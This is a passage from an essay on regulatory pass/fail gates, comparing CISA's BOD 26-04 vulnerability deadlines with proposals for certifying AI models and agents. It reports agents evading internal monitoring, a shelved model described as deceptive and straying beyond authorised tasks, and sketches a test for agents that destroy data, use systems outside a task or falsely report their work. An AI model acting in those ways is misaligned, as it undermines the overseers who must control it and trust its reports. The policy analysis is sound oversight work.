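| Exposure of the system | 0.48 |
| Impact on the organisation's mission | 0.15 |
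| Impact on safety | 0.12 |
| Final action, for an organisation using the software | 0.30 |

Five of the six analysts had designed the system, so analysts who hadn't might agree even less. CERT/CC later rewrote several definitions but didn't repeat the experiment with them. It cautions that kappa isn't strictly comparable between questions with different numbers of answers, and the two questions with the lowest agreement had five each.

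The answer to the disputed question about mission also greatly affects workload. Of the 600 Microsoft flaws studied in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, more than 300 fell into the three most urgent categories in use when the researchers set that answer to "high", but fewer than 60 did when they set it to "medium".

### Four questions and a deadline

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which is compulsory for federal civilian agencies and replaced the flat deadlines for known exploited flaws. Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, notes that the directive does not use the CVSS score.

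Agencies answer four yes-or-no questions about each flaw on each machine, which CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out. Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network? Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? Can an attacker automate every step of the attack? Would the attacker gain total or only partial control? There are 16 combinations, and CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each:

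| Exposed? | Automatable? | In KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | Not in KEV, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 days, plus investigation | 3 days | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | 3 days, plus investigation | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | 3 days, plus investigation | 14 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | No | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

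The investigation is a check for signs that an attacker has already got in. The deadline depends on the combination of answers, not just the number of dangerous ones, so a flaw with two dangerous answers could have a deadline of 14 or 60 days. Even a table this small loses detail in summaries. Tenable's article gives the three-day deadline to every catalogued flaw that allows total control, but the deadline is 14 days if the machine is internal and attackers can't automate the attack.

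The invented shop isn't a federal agency, but applying the table to its server would give quite different results from a card-industry scan. If attackers can automate the easy leak and the crash flaw but not the hard leak, the shop would have 14 days to fix the first two and 60 to fix the hard leak. The scan fails the server for the easy leak and lets the other two flaws remain indefinitely. However, the table covers individual flaws and gives no deadline for the unsupported operating system, which fails the scan automatically.

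The new rules also reward changes that reduce risk. An agency gets more time to fix a flaw if it takes the affected machine off the internet. The deadline can shorten as soon as CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalogue. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

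In one urgent case in late October, agencies had until Thursday of that week to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language common on websites, that could let attackers take over web servers without a password (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*). But the directive's full timetable doesn't bind agencies until 7 December 2026, so its results are still unknown.

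Missing data could be the biggest weakness. CISA promised to publish the answers to every question except exposure, but Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVEs had the necessary SSVC data when CISA issued the directive. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells the missing answers. Carpenter adds that few commercial scanners could use such data, though NIST had agreed to include it in the National Vulnerability Database from 17 June.

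FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for US government agencies, is now adopting the same approach. Most certified services have relied on monthly vulnerability scans. FedRAMP (2026) called those scans insufficient and made rules based on exposure and exploitability compulsory from 7 December. A provider that isn't ready can keep its certificate under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise, so missing information doesn't help them. These rules are good evidence that an enforceable gate doesn't need a single severity score, although no provider has yet lost a certificate under them.

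### Using an AI score as an alarm

An AI regulator could likewise use a benchmark as a reason to examine a model more closely, but never as sufficient grounds for approval. If four of 40 models were dangerous, and a cheap test flagged 95% of dangerous models and 30% of the others, evaluators would study about 15 models in depth instead of 40. There would still be nearly a one-in-five chance that the test missed at least one dangerous model, so evaluators should also study a few randomly chosen unflagged models.

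An alarm delays a release by weeks, while a failed gate blocks it, so developers have less reason to game a test that only raises an alarm, though they would still prefer to avoid the delay. An alarm does nothing unless somebody has decided in advance who investigates and who can hold the model back. SpaceXAI, for example, hasn't published what result on its honesty benchmark would stop a release.

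### Separate marks and confidence limits

Separate pass marks stop a good result on insults from making up for a bad one on biological weapons. But they also give a safe model more chances to fail by bad luck. If a safe model takes ten separate tests and has a 5% chance of failing each one by accident, it will fail at least one about 40% of the time. A regulator can reduce this risk with larger tests, but they cost more.

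A confidence limit accounts for the size of the test. With a 5% limit on the average failure rate, a model passes with 49 failures in 1,000 requests. If the developer must instead show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, the model can fail at most 38 of the 1,000 requests, or one if the test has only 100.

This gives developers a good reason to support longer tests. A model whose true failure rate is 3% would pass the 1,000-request version about 94% of the time but the 100-request version only 19% of the time. The rule would be hard on small developers if they had to pay for the testing. It assumes that the requests are independent and representative.

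### Secret questions and public results

Keeping test questions unpublished makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the answers. Keeping them secret also depends on the tester's own security. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a certification body holding secret questions would be a more tempting target.

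If a tester publishes its raw results, including each response and the judge's verdict, anyone can recount the failures or apply a different definition of a refusal. But this would also reveal the questions and, in some tests, usable instructions for causing harm. A sensible compromise would be to publish the counts for each harm immediately, release questions once they are no longer used, and give the regulator everything. Dangerous responses would stay private, so the public would have to trust the regulator about the most serious results.

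### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might claim that the public can't get meaningful help with a biological weapon from its chatbot. The developer would divide this claim into smaller ones, for instance that a filter blocks most such requests, the model refuses most of the rest, and staff detect people who keep trying. It would then give evidence for each and state what would make the argument fail.

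A good safety case makes weak assumptions visible. If each of those three defences misses one dangerous attempt in ten, and the misses are independent, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. If any wording that fools the filter also fools the model, the figure is one in 100. A good safety case has to address whether the misses are independent, because three excellent test scores would not show this.

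OpenAI has introduced safety cases and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes the argument and wants it to succeed. A reviewer can fail to notice that a long, well-written document omits a danger. Reviewers may also disagree, and their conclusions are harder to enforce than a numerical score.

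### Evaluators inside the laboratories

One way to check such an argument is to put outsiders where the evidence is. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced its agreements with METR and three other organisations. They are Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, Transluce, which builds tools for examining models, and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. The terms differ:

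| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | An agreed scope for each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes its conclusions; Anthropic has no veto | Each organisation publishes independently |
| Company's control | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

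Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises Anthropic's lack of a veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) focuses more on the redactions. Both matter, because a company that can't block a report may still be able to remove the passage that explains it. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

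Inside access can reveal problems that no model benchmark would. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and they found that when they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since started monitoring these runs for its most capable models.

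Access also lets an evaluator compare a company's public account with its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the estimate, but it gave only the side of the threshold the figure fell on and left out how close it was.

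Evaluators can limit this loss by showing where they relied on private evidence. For an earlier review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) tries to mark each place where such evidence affected its conclusions. Readers still can't check the evidence, but they can see which conclusions depend on it.

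The strongest criticism is about independence. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that similar ties could disqualify a financial auditor. The essay predates the October terms, and METR had by then announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, which should help with staffing. Neither the terms nor the funding gives METR legal authority. Dario Amodei has compared the arrangement to bank supervisors working alongside a bank's employees, but a bank can't end its supervision by cancelling an agreement.

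### A release that internal tests stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the model after internal tests. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

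Giving up a flagship release is expensive, so this is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's tests can affect its decisions. It also shows that a company can stop a release without an outsider setting a pass mark. Jain's explanation is believable partly because it was unflattering.

Outsiders could confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't come out in October and that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. From the public reports, they couldn't tell which tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed, by how much, whether OpenAI had set the standard before seeing the results, or whether other problems contributed to the decision. METR's public list of its work up to 5 November includes no evaluation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

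The most useful missing fact is how GPT-6.2 Astra did on the same tests. If it met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, the gate worked as intended. The November release would be much weaker evidence of that if OpenAI changed the tests or the standard between the two models. OpenAI could settle this by publishing both models' results alongside the standard, or by letting one of its four outside assessors publish them. Even then, outsiders would only have a case in which the tests stopped a model, and a company has less reason to publicise a case in which it overrode them.

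### The case for numbers

Most of these alternatives rely more on judgement, which has serious faults too. A developer can choose a friendly assessor, or an assessor can become friendly after months in the same office. Two competent assessors can disagree, as CERT/CC's pilot showed. A regulator that wants to punish a company for a bad judgement has to prove that no reasonable person would have made it. When xAI replaced its 50% limit on lying with an overall judgement, outsiders lost their only simple way to catch it breaking its own rule.

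A numerical score still depends on judgement, because someone has to answer the questions behind it. When Wunder and colleagues asked professionals to rate the same flaws a second time, most changed their CVSS ratings. But a numerical rule lets a regulator make the hardest judgements while writing the test, before anyone knows which company will fail. A small agency can also enforce such a rule against a very large company.

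BOD 26-04 is a possible model for combining the two. It keeps the questions about exploitation, exposure and technical impact, on which CERT/CC's analysts agreed most, and drops those about mission and safety, on which they agreed least. Jonathan Spring, who took part in that pilot, now advises CISA and helped explain the directive to the public. CISA may have had other reasons for its choice, but different people can apply the resulting rule in much the same way. The drawback is that a flaw in a hospital's system gets the same deadline as an otherwise identical flaw in a staff canteen's system.

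An AI gate could likewise use fixed numbers for what testers can count reliably and leave the rest to a published judgement.

### One gate, specified in full

The following specification is for an invented regulator that certifies AI agents for routine software maintenance. Software maintenance is an easier subject than biological weapons because testers can detect most failures from computer records and can safely publish them.

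| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a task gives the agent an opportunity to cause one of three harms, it does so less than 1% of the time. The harms are destroying data without permission, using accounts or systems outside the task, and giving a false report of its work. |
| Test | The agent works in simulated company systems on unpublished tasks that resemble ordinary work. Logs and file comparisons decide most results. Two people who don't know the developer's name decide unclear ones. |
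| Sample size | 1,050 different tasks for each harm, 3,150 in all, with one run of each. |
| Pass mark | At most five failures for each harm. The regulator then reviews a safety case covering risks outside the test, and may still refuse a certificate. |
| Tester | The regulator draws an approved tester by lot and pays it from a levy on all developers. A developer may try again only after changing the agent, and faces new tasks. |
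| Exceptions | The regulator, not the developer, decides. It publishes its reasons and any limits on use. An exception lasts 90 days, and the result remains a fail. |
| Published record | The exact version and instructions tested, every attempt, failures for each harm, a description of each failure, and the reason for each redaction. The regulator receives all the logs. |
| Review date | Six months after the test comes into use, or sooner if most agents make no mistakes. A certificate expires after six months or when the developer changes the agent. |

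The regulator should also explain why it chose 1%, which neither the card industry nor China did for its own pass mark. It might reason that a customer running 100 such tasks a week would see fewer than one incident of each kind a week, and that backups and staff checks could handle them. Anyone who thinks 1% is too lenient, perhaps for a hospital, could then challenge that reasoning. The mark would be hard for current models to meet if they behaved as they have in other tests. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, the best model broke the rules in 7.8% of runs, which would mean about 82 failures in 1,050.

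A much smaller test, with 299 tasks and no failures allowed, would support the same claim with 95% confidence. But an agent with a true failure rate of 0.2% would fail it 45% of the time. With 1,050 tasks and five permitted failures, that agent would pass each part about 98% of the time and all three parts about 94% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would still fail each part about 43% of the time, even though it satisfies the claim. Writing 3,150 tasks that really differ from one another would probably be the greatest expense.

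The limit on new attempts matters because an agent with a true rate of exactly 1% has nearly a 5% chance of passing one part by luck. With four attempts, its chance of passing that part at least once would be almost 19%. The published record would at least show how many attempts the developer needed.

This gate wouldn't fully solve test awareness, so the safety case should include a plan to check a random sample of real work after release, with customers' permission. The regulator should withdraw the certificate if the results are clearly worse than in the test.

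Here is how one agent might do:

| Harm | Failures | Measured rate | Upper limit, with 95% confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying data | 2 of 1,050 | 0.19% | 0.60% | Pass |
| Going outside the task | 4 of 1,050 | 0.38% | 0.87% | Pass |
| False reports | 7 of 1,050 | 0.67% | 1.25% | Fail |
| All three together | 13 of 3,150 | 0.41% | 0.66% | No pass mark |

A gate that pooled the results would have certified this agent comfortably. Under the separate marks, the agent fails because of its false reports, and the developer can read what happened in all seven cases. The developer can retrain the agent and have it tested on 3,150 new tasks, or ask for a 90-day exception that allows sales only to customers whose own staff check the agent's reports against its logs.
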